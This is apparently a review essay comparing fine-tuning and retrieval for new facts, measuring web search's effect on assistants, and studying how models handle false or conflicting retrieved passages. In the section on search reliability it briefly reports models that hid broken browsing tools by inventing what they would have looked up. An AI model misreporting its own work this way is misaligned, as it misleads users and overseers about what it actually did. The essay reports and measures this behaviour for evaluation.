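Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the unmodified models could answer almost none of the questions about these events without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, Mistral could answer about 3% of the questions without guessing at first, 9% after continued pretraining, 54% with retrieval and 75% after supervised fine-tuning.

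That last figure is a poor measure of how well a model learns facts from news articles, because the training and test questions came from the same texts. Yang, Song and colleagues cut the articles into passages of 200 tokens, roughly a paragraph each. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote two questions about every passage, and the researchers trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested it on GPT-4's. A paragraph contains only a few facts worth asking about, so many test questions probably covered a fact the model had already practised, in question form, up to 20 times.

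A company could do the same with its own documents, but the result tells a developer little about facts that no practice question covers.

The supervised model also gave its answers differently. The researchers added a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into one score per option, and trained it along with the model. For the other versions, they took whichever letter from A to D the model rated most probable. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may sometimes have identified the right answer but still favoured the wrong letter. Three worked examples in the retrieval prompt would have reduced this problem without removing it.

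Two other results suggest that practice at the task matters. Llama 2 7B Instruct, which had general training in following instructions but none on these events, scored 8 points higher with retrieval than plain Llama 2 7B. Supervised fine-tuning was also about as effective on QASC, a set of eight-option school science questions, as on the new events, raising Mistral's accuracy in physics from 35.4% to 80.6%. The models' earlier training had largely covered this science, so fine-tuning should have had less to add than it did for new events. Such a large gain therefore suggests that the models were also learning how to do the test.

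Continued pretraining may have been at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers split the articles into 1,000-token chunks for this training, but their general settings cut every training sequence off at 300 tokens. It is unclear from the paper whether that limit applied here. If it did, the models were trained on less than half of the text.

The study did not test supervised fine-tuning combined with retrieval, where a model is trained on questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, as in RAFT. A developer choosing between the two methods would want that result. Without it, the study can't separate the benefit of access to the news from the benefit of training on the task.

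### Medical training beats retrieval on an exam

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested all four versions with small models that a clinic could run on its own computer. The general model was Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights. The medical model was MedGemma 4B, which Google made by training Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. Both answered 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam.

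| Accuracy (%) | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Medical training added 6.8 points, and retrieval made little difference to either model. To check whether these differences could be due to chance, Buskila used McNemar's test. Because every version answered the same questions, the test can ignore those that two versions both got right or both got wrong, and count only the rest. MedGemma was right and Gemma wrong on 231 questions, and Gemma was right and MedGemma wrong on 144. If the two models were equally good, these 375 questions should split roughly in half, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

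(|231 − 144| − 1)² ÷ (231 + 144) = 86² ÷ 375 ≈ 19.7.

For equally good models, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, and a value near 20 is very unlikely.

In the same test, adding retrieved passages turned 156 of Gemma's wrong answers into right ones and 145 of its right answers into wrong ones. The passages changed the outcome on almost a quarter of the exam, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points, so retrieval might have helped slightly, but by far less than the 30 or 40 points in the news studies.

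Buskila suggests four reasons, which the experiment can't separate. Exam questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, so finding a relevant fact may not be enough. The retrieved text may also have been unsuitable, because it came from the explanations attached to questions in another medical exam collection, which are broad but not authoritative. A model with 4 billion weights may have trouble reading three extra passages while it works through a case. And MedGemma had probably already learned much of what the passages contained.

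The corpus is the weakest part of the comparison. The retriever returned at least one passage for 96% of the queries, but nobody measured how often the passages contained the information needed to answer the question. Buskila sensibly left out the test questions' own sources to avoid leaking answers, but this makes the passages more likely to match the questions poorly. MedGemma was trained on Google's much larger medical dataset. The experiment compares two products that a clinic might choose between, but it doesn't show whether the same information works better in the weights or in the prompt.

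Buskila also notes that either model may have seen the exam questions in training, and sees no reason to think this favours one over the other. But a training set built around medicine seems more likely to include the exam questions or similar ones, so some of MedGemma's lead could come from having trained on them.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table gives one model's results from each comparison that has published figures for the separate versions. The figures for Ovadia and colleagues' exam subjects are averages over ten tests, and those for Soudani and colleagues were obtained with a real retriever.

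| Study and model | Questions | Training | Neither | Training only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 2023 news, multiple choice | Articles and paraphrases | 48.1 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Exam subjects, multiple choice | Articles | 62.2 | 63.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Soudani and colleagues, Mistral 7B | PopQA, free text | Questions and answers | 21.5 | 30.7 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
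| Balaguer and colleagues, GPT-4 (fully correct) | Farming, free text | Questions and answers | 36 | 45 | 60 | 61 |
| Yang, Song and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 2024 news, multiple choice | Articles | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | – |
| Yang, Song and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 2024 news, multiple choice | Questions and answers | 27.6 | 81.3 | 65.4 | – |
| Buskila, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | Medical exam, multiple choice | Broad medical data | 46.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 51.4 |

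Retrieval helps much more with new facts than with old ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested the same models and methods on both, and retrieval raised scores by an average of 6 points on the older exam subjects and 35 on the news. However, newness doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning won on the 2024 news, because those facts were just as new to the models.

The form of the training data explains more. Continued pretraining on articles or their paraphrases lost to retrieval in all three rows where researchers tried it. Training on questions and answers did better than retrieval in Yang, Song and colleagues' experiment, but lost in Soudani and colleagues', Balaguer and colleagues', and Sturm and colleagues'. The last is the most useful comparison because Sturm and colleagues, like Yang, Song and colleagues, trained and tested on questions from the same source texts. Training on closely related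 questions is therefore not enough to beat retrieval.

The BMW models had to write their answers, whereas the models in the 2024 news study used a layer trained to pick from four options, which is easier because it requires recognising a name rather than producing it. The BMW models also went through their training questions only once or twice, while the news models went through theirs up to 20 times. Either difference could explain the gap between the two results, and repeating the news experiment with free-text answers could show which one does.

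The need for reasoning and the poor match between the corpus and the questions most likely explain the medical exam result. In Buskila's test, retrieval introduced almost as many errors as it corrected. In Ovadia and colleagues' news test, the collection contained the source of every question, so poor passages were less likely to cause errors. The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate because no study varied the reasoning required while keeping the corpus the same. The 2024 news questions required combining facts, and retrieval still added about 40 points. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had written each question from a single paragraph, so one good passage could supply everything the model needed.

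Model size doesn't explain the opposite conclusions. Retrieval beat fine-tuning at every size Soudani and colleagues tested, and in Sturm and colleagues' tests of models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o. Size does seem to affect whether adding training to retrieval is worthwhile, though Balaguer and colleagues' GPT-4 results don't fit a rule that only small models benefit.

Whether adding fine-tuning to retrieval helps also depends on the retriever. With an ideal retriever, fine-tuning lowered Mistral's PopQA score from 80.3% to 78.4%. With a real one, it raised the score from 60.1% to 61.2%. The formula r × a + (1 − r) × b predicts this pattern if fine-tuning makes a model slightly worse at reading good passages (a) but better at answering when the retriever misses (b). On the other two sets, where the same retriever missed less often, fine-tuning still lowered Mistral's score.

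The evidence favours retrieval when the collection contains the answers and the questions mainly ask for facts. Training can be more accurate when the questions closely resemble the training material, or when the retrieved text is of little use. None of these studies tested a current leading model. Stronger models recall more facts and interpret text more accurately, so the size of each gain is probably different today.

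### What the accuracy scores leave out

In the three multiple-choice studies, the models had no way to abstain. Ovadia et al. and Yang, Song et al. counted the most probable option as the model's answer, however low its probability. Buskila's prompt required one of four letters. In the 2024 news study, the prompt told the model to use only the retrieved passages, but the scoring method still assigned it a letter when those passages didn't contain the answer.

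The models that answered in free text could have written "I don't know", but none of the three studies counted such responses separately or gave credit for them. Soudani and colleagues marked an answer as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so "I don't know" counted as wrong. They acknowledge that a model could get credit for listing several names if one of them was correct.

Allowing abstention could change the ranking. With a penalty of λ = 3 for each wrong answer, Mistral's supervised version in the 2024 news study scores 81.3 − 3 × 18.7 = 25.2 points per 100 questions, and the retrieval version scores 65.4 − 3 × 34.6 = −38.4. The retrieval version would overtake the supervised one if it abstained on just over 61% of the questions it got wrong and kept all its right answers. This assumes that the supervised version still answered every question, though it might learn to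 abstain too. Forced-choice results don't show which version would be better at recognising its own errors.

Further training can also add both correct and incorrect statements to a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of expected facts that models included in their farming advice by 22 to 25 points. For GPT-4o mini, however, precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell by 11 points. A test that checked only for the expected facts would have missed this drop. The paper also suggests some of the gain may come from bringing out knowledge the models already had. It didn't test retrieval, so it can't show which method gives the better balance of correct and incorrect statements.

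Sturm and colleagues did take the cost of errors into account. They assumed that checking each answer costs $0.10 of a person's time, and that finding the answer by hand costs $1 if the system keeps failing. On the fault reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 for each question eventually solved, more than having a person do the work from the start. Retrieval was cheaper overall, despite its longer prompts, because people had to step in less often. The calculation includes the full $0.10 even when a system returns no answer, though such a response would take almost no time to check.

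### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would give both methods the same information and the same practice at answering, so that only the place where the model gets its facts differs. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers collect documents published after the models' training ended, along with older documents on similar subjects. They list the facts in each one and divide the facts at random into two halves.
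2. They train each model on many varied rewrites of all the documents, but write practice questions about only the first half of the facts. The test covers both halves. If training helps only with the first half, the practice questions are doing the work.
3. They give the retrieval version the same amount of practice, using questions and passages about unrelated subjects. It then learns how to read and answer without learning the facts in the test. An untouched model, a model with only this practice and a model with both methods complete the comparison.
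4. They run retrieval on the full collection, and again with the right passage removed for a known share of questions. This shows how accurate each version is when the retriever succeeds and when it fails.
5. Every version answers in free text, under instructions that allow abstention and state the penalty for a wrong answer. One grader counts right, wrong and abstained responses for all of them.

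The test should include questions about single facts, questions that combine facts from separate documents, and questions that apply a fact to a new case. The researchers should repeat it with small models and a current leading one. If two versions disagree on about 24% of questions, as Gemma did with and without retrieval, about 2,100 questions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

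If supervised fine-tuning lost its advantage once the retrieval version had equal practice answering questions, the 2024 news result would mostly reflect skill at taking the test. If it kept its advantage on facts that no practice question had covered, that would be strong evidence that weights can supply new facts more reliably than retrieved passages can.

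## How much web search improves current AI assistants

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pair a large model with a search engine that the model can call. These models store far more facts than the 7-billion-weight models in most of the controlled comparisons, so search may improve their answers less. The simplest way to measure the improvement is to ask one model the same questions with search off and then on. Several teams have done this, but the best-known scores come from two Google tests that use different questions for memory and for search.

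### FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes both tests. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that a model must answer from its weights, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The team started with questions that had interested many users and kept those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each one using search, and the team kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. Five open models then tried the remaining questions without search, and the team dropped any that a model got right. Finally, three people checked each question and answer.

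FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which need more than one fact. The team made about half of them by taking simple questions about obscure subjects and replacing the subject's name with a description, for example by changing "the birthplace of John Lennon" to "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Others combine several Wikipedia pages or follow a chain of facts in Google's database, for example to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). People wrote the remaining 328, aiming for questions that no single search would answer. For two of the four kinds of question, the team kept only those that a Gemini model had failed to answer correctly even with search. It then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

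All models use the same search engine, Brave, so a model gains nothing from its maker having a better one. These are the results for six of the 15 models, in percentages:

| | Memory: accuracy | Memory: attempted accuracy | Memory: abstained | Search: accuracy | Search: attempted accuracy | Search: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 64.5 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
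| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 64.3 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 49.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 87.5 | 22.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 67.3 | 85.0 | 20.9 |

All 15 models had higher attempted accuracy on the search test. Eight models abstained less on that test, and seven abstained more. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate was 45 points lower, while Claude 4.5 Opus's was about 3 points higher.

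Abstention also affects which model scores higher on the search test. GPT-5's share of correct answers was 4.5 percentage points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus's, but it also answered more questions incorrectly, about 13.2% compared with 9.9%. Claude therefore scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, exceeds about 1.4.

Subtracting a model's memory score from its search score doesn't reliably measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions and were filtered differently. The difference is 43 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the scores don't show how Claude would do on the search questions without search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* comes close to making this mistake when it concludes from the two sets of scores that all models do significantly better when they can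 search. The filters may also have made the search test harder for Google's own models, since Gemini models did the filtering and related models often fail on the same questions.

The paper contains one direct comparison. On the rewritten questions, like the one about Yoko Ono's spouse, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. A gain of eight percentage points is small for questions designed to need search, though those models were older than most in the table.

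### Short answers, long answers and citations

Search helps most when a web page states the answer outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the thinking version of GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% with web search. The two figures come from separate runs, but small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so the score with search has almost no room to improve.

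The system card also compares longer answers with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of concepts or of particular people, places and things, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the percentage of claims with errors:

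| | GPT-5 thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies, but only 24–43% of those in the LongFact answers. Biographies probably benefit more because they depend on dates and places that a model may have seen only a few times. On all three sets, the newer model made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it, so between these two models, better training reduced errors more than adding a browser did.

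These rates cover only the claims a model makes. A model could lower its rate by writing less, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of claims alongside the percentages. The grader also reads the same web as the models, so a false web page could mislead both.

Fan and colleagues set a much harder task. They prepared 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model then looked up the source, reading the full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination, even if it was true, when the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Programming responses counted as hallucinations if they used a package or function that doesn't exist.

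Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's rate of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest the models differed because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that it couldn't open.

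Each model did slightly worse with search in one field. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions, and Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming. These figures are based on at most 1,500 claims and 600 responses, so both rises could be due to chance. Still, search clearly didn't bring the large gains in these two cases that it brought on medical and research questions.

### Fewer abstentions and fewer errors

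None of those comparisons shows how many abstentions turn into right answers when a model can search, and how many turn into wrong ones. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training ended as far as they knew. Each question offered "Not enough information to answer" as a fifth option. Two inexpensive models gave these results:

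| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no search | 36.5% | 14.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, search | 82.5% | 3.5% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no search | 23.5% | 6.5% | 70.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, search | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.5% |

Both models abstained much less with search and gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 72% to 96%. Some of the remaining abstentions were probably reasonable, because a few questions referred to an unnamed article or had a wrong answer in the key.

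A search tool improves accuracy little if the model rarely uses it. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. Its overall accuracy rose only from 39% to 42%, and it still abstained on 47% of questions. It searched on 34% of questions with a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", but on only 2% of those without one. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on nearly all questions with a cue and about 80% of those without one. On 200 well-known facts, these two models searched only 1% of the time.

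Pathirage and Srijomkwan report several flaws in their study. GPT-5 mini received different instructions from the other models, and the five answer options made some questions guessable. The test software also recorded Gemini 2.5 Flash as searching every time and may have lost Claude 3.5 Haiku's search results, so those two models' results with search are weak evidence of how much search helps.

Assistants also have to recognise when search isn't working. OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, then measured how often a model hid the problem, for example by making up what it should have looked up. GPT-5 thinking hid it in 11% of responses and o3 in 61%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar test, in which the model has to mention that search is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention it ten times as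 often as GPT-6 Astra.

### Does search help weaker models catch up?

On FACTS Parametric, 61 points separate the best and worst models. On FACTS Search, only 24 do. The tests' different questions could account for some of that change, but there is a good reason to expect search to narrow the gap. If search finds sufficient text for a share r of the questions for both models, the difference in their accuracy is

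r × (a₁ − a₂) + (1 − r) × (b₁ − b₂),

where a and b are again a model's accuracy with and without sufficient text. Suppose two models read equally well, but one gets 60% right when search fails and the other 20%. If search succeeds on 80% of questions, the gap between them is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Weaker models often search and read less well too, which adds to the first term.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how much web search improves AI assistants, using 783 questions about facts dated before May 2024. Each model could search up to twice. The latest runs are from August 2026.

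| Accuracy (%) | No search | Search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 33.3 |

The smaller models gained more than twice as much from search as the larger ones, and the gap between the two GPT models shrank from 23 points to 6. The difference narrowed less when measured by the ratio of failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 2.2 times as many questions as Sonnet 4.6 without search, and on 1.9 times as many with it. Similarly, on OpenAI's biographies, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 thinking fell from 20.5 points to 4.7, but o3 still made almost six times as many errors.

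Part of the smaller models' gain may come from abstaining less, but Kale doesn't report abstentions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most questions in Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified, so its low accuracy from memory may partly reflect caution.

Kale's figures for the larger models are also inconsistent. A separate count of the answers that changed with search implies that GPT-5 got at most 47% right from memory, and Sonnet 4.6 at most 52%. If those counts are correct, the larger models led the smaller ones by much less without search than the higher figures suggest. GPT-5's 40-point lead over GPT-5 mini on FACTS Parametric makes the higher figures more plausible, but how much search narrowed the gap remains uncertain.

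The reported calibration has a similar problem. Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident, and reports a Brier score of 0.29 for GPT-5 with search. But a model that was right 90.7% of the time and assigned 100% confidence to every answer would score only 0.093. A score of 0.29 would require low confidence in many right answers, so overconfidence can't fully explain it.

The choice of search system can matter more than the choice of model. Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, such as who now runs a company. With their makers' built-in search, the four models scored 61–71%. Kale then sent each question to Google, had the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and gave it that summary. All four models scored 85–91% this way, so Claude Haiku 4.5 with this simple pipeline beat GPT-5 with built-in search. This was partly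 because the pipeline always searched, whereas the models with built-in search skipped searching on 6–13% of the questions and got all of those wrong. Most of the other failures came from badly written queries or poor sources, and at most 17% came from misusing good results.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. It tested how well five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models detect and correct hallucinations. Web search helped the weaker models more, but even with it they could still do worse than the best models without it. Search also made the models less likely to answer that they were uncertain.

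### The newest models

Reports on more recent models tend to give results with web search or without it, but not both. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results don't separate answers with browsing from answers without it. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

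According to AI Tool Briefing's *GPT-5.3 Instant Review*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8% less than GPT-5.2 Instant with web access and 19.7% less without it. If the questions were the same in both conditions, the ratio of the error rate with the web to the rate without it fell by about 9% (0.732 ÷ 0.803 ≈ 0.91), so search became slightly more useful in the newer model. We can't calculate how much search helped either model without the actual error rates.

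Anthropic reports that, without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers. With search, Mythos 5 scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, a different set of questions, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The closest to a direct comparison is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on it without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for these models. The summary doesn't name the tools, which may have included more than search, and much of the exam's difficulty lies in reasoning rather than in finding facts.

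These results do not show how much search adds to GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. As models store more facts in their weights, search should help less with older facts but no less with events after their training data ends, so an average over both would hide the difference. Developers could show how much search helps by publishing the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers to the same questions with search off and on, separately for old and new facts, along with the search engine and the number of searches allowed.

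## What happens when retrieved text is wrong or contradicts the model

A web search can return a page that contradicts the answer the model would have given from its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they disagree about which the model should follow. Supporters of retrieval want it to follow its sources. If a shop has shortened its returns period, its assistant has to give customers the new figure, even if the model learned the old one in training. Supporters of parametric knowledge want the model to be able to reject a bad source. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) mentions headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned a mistaken or satirical page. A model of that size had surely learned enough in training to reject the advice.

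### Why no fixed rule is best

The model's memory may be right or wrong about a question, and so may the passage, which gives four combinations:

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Both give the right answer | Only memory gives the right answer |
| Memory wrong | Only the passage gives the right answer | Neither gives the right answer |

Suppose that a model's memory is right on 60% of questions, that 80% of retrieved passages are right, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Both sources are right on 48% of questions, only the passage on 32%, only memory on 12%, and neither on 8%. A model that always trusts the passage gets 80% right, and one that always trusts memory gets 60%. A model that always picks the correct source when there is one gets 92%. On the remaining 8%, it can avoid an error only by abstaining.

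A real model sometimes picks the wrong side. Let m be the share of questions that its memory gets right and q the share of passages that are right. When only the passage is right, the model follows it with frequency f. When only memory is right, the model keeps to memory with frequency g. If it always answers correctly when both are right, its accuracy is

m × q + (1 − m) × q × f + m × (1 − q) × g.

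A model that always follows the passage scores q. Choosing beats following when

m × (1 − q) × g > (1 − m) × q × (1 − f),

which means that the model saves more right answers from false passages than it loses by rejecting true ones.

A more cautious system could abstain whenever memory and passage disagree. In the example, it would answer 48% of questions correctly and none incorrectly, assuming memory and passage never make the same mistake. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, always following the text scores 80 − 20λ per 100 questions, while abstaining on every conflict scores 48. Abstaining is therefore better when λ exceeds 1.6.

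### ClashEval

Wu and colleagues measured how models respond when retrieved text contradicts what they remember. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions from web pages about drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places in Wikipedia. Each model answered first from memory, then with an excerpt from the page in its prompt. In some excerpts, the researchers had altered the answer. They changed numbers using ten multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

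The first three columns of figures cover cases in which only memory was right, and the last covers cases in which only the passage was right. All are percentages:

| | Kept the right answer | Took the false answer from the passage | Gave some other answer | Took the right answer from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
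| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, models dropped over 60% of their right answers for false ones, but this is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's rate was 60.8%. The paper also gives its "context bias" as 30.4%, exactly half that rate, apparently because the calculation divides by both kinds of conflict together.

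With these rates, accuracy in the invented example is 83.9% for Claude Opus and 80.8% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's choices are hardly better than always following the passage. If 95% of the passages were right, always following them would give 95%, and Claude Opus's choices would give only 93%. Its choices are more accurate than always following the passage when more than about 10% of passages are false. For a model whose memory was right 90% of the time, that threshold would drop to about 2%, so following false passages loses more accuracy as models store more facts. A shop with well-kept documents therefore has good reason to want a model that follows the passage, but someone searching the open web does not.

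The further a passage's answer was from a model's own, the less likely the model was to accept it. GPT-4o's answer from memory for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 20 mg, and the reference answer was 30 mg. When the passage gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When it gave 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg. This protects users from absurd errors, but a dose that is 50% too high is more dangerous than an absurd one because a reader is less likely to notice the error.

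The model's confidence in its answer from memory also had a modest effect. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the subject. Even at the highest of these rates, a fully confident model would be only 45 points less likely to follow the passage than one with no confidence.

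The models followed false passages partly because the standard prompt told them to use the retrieved text to answer and didn't say that it might be wrong. When a looser prompt let GPT-4 use its own judgement, it followed the passages less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did. The altered excerpts also looked like ordinary reference pages, so a model could check them only against its memory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that false passages were far more common than in normal use, so the rates don't predict how often a deployed system repeats an error.

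A model's memory can have more influence when the prompt contains several passages. Xie et al., in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accepted coherent, convincing evidence against their own answers. But when some of the evidence agreed with a model's memory and some contradicted it, the model tended to favor the evidence that agreed.

### Newer models

Since 2024, researchers have looked more closely at how a model answers before it reads any retrieved text. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* introduces a test called PAVE, which sorts a model's first verdict on a claim by whether it was correct and whether it was confident. This separates lucky guesses, which the model should give up easily, from answers it has learned well.

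The largest recent test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), put 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages to each of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Three language models classified the causes of all 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found sufficiently relevant text, and in 32.7% it had answered from a source on the same theme that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

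Reading a correct source well corresponds to the last column of the ClashEval table, where the 2024 models already did well. The audit provides much less evidence about false sources, because the pages that misled the chatbots were mostly accurate but described something slightly different. In Hu and colleagues' 2026 tests, the two strongest models failed mainly because of conflicting pages, which suggests that weighing sources is still difficult. Neither study repeats ClashEval's alterations, so they don't show whether newer models abandon fewer correct answers when given false passages.

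The Stanford HAI audit also planted errors in the questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of these errors but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70% correctly, often because its search returned the right facts anyway. GPT-5 answered 19% correctly. These models can evidently detect a contradiction and still answer as if it weren't there, so researchers need to score detection and the final answer separately.

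### Irrelevant passages

Unlike a false passage, which gives a wrong answer, an irrelevant passage gives no answer, so the model should ignore it. Recognizing that a page about boot care doesn't give a returns deadline requires no knowledge of the subject. Developers can train models to ignore irrelevant passages by including distractors in the training prompts, as RAFT does. Irrelevant passages can also make a model refuse a question it could have answered.

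Adding documents to a prompt can make a model less likely to accept a false passage, but also less accurate when the passage is true. Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar topics to each prompt. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the altered passage was wrong, it took the false answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. But accuracy with the correct passage in the prompt also fell, from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus and from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o. A developer who tests a system only on false passages would miss this drop in accuracy.

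Irrelevant passages are hardest for a model to handle when they look relevant. For one question in the Stanford audit, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave a figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. Both figures may be correct, since the pages may count different groups or years. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and at least 88.9% in each of the other regions, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site when answering Hindi questions. A model has to recognize when a page contains the answer to a different question. Teaching it to distrust bad sources wouldn't fix this, because the page can come from a source that isn't bad, such as English Wikipedia.

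### False claims on the open web

A company can check its own documents, but some people publish web pages to mislead. NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots every month with questions about false claims in the news. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The newsletter Popular Information reports that NewsGuard also found that the share of questions the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year.

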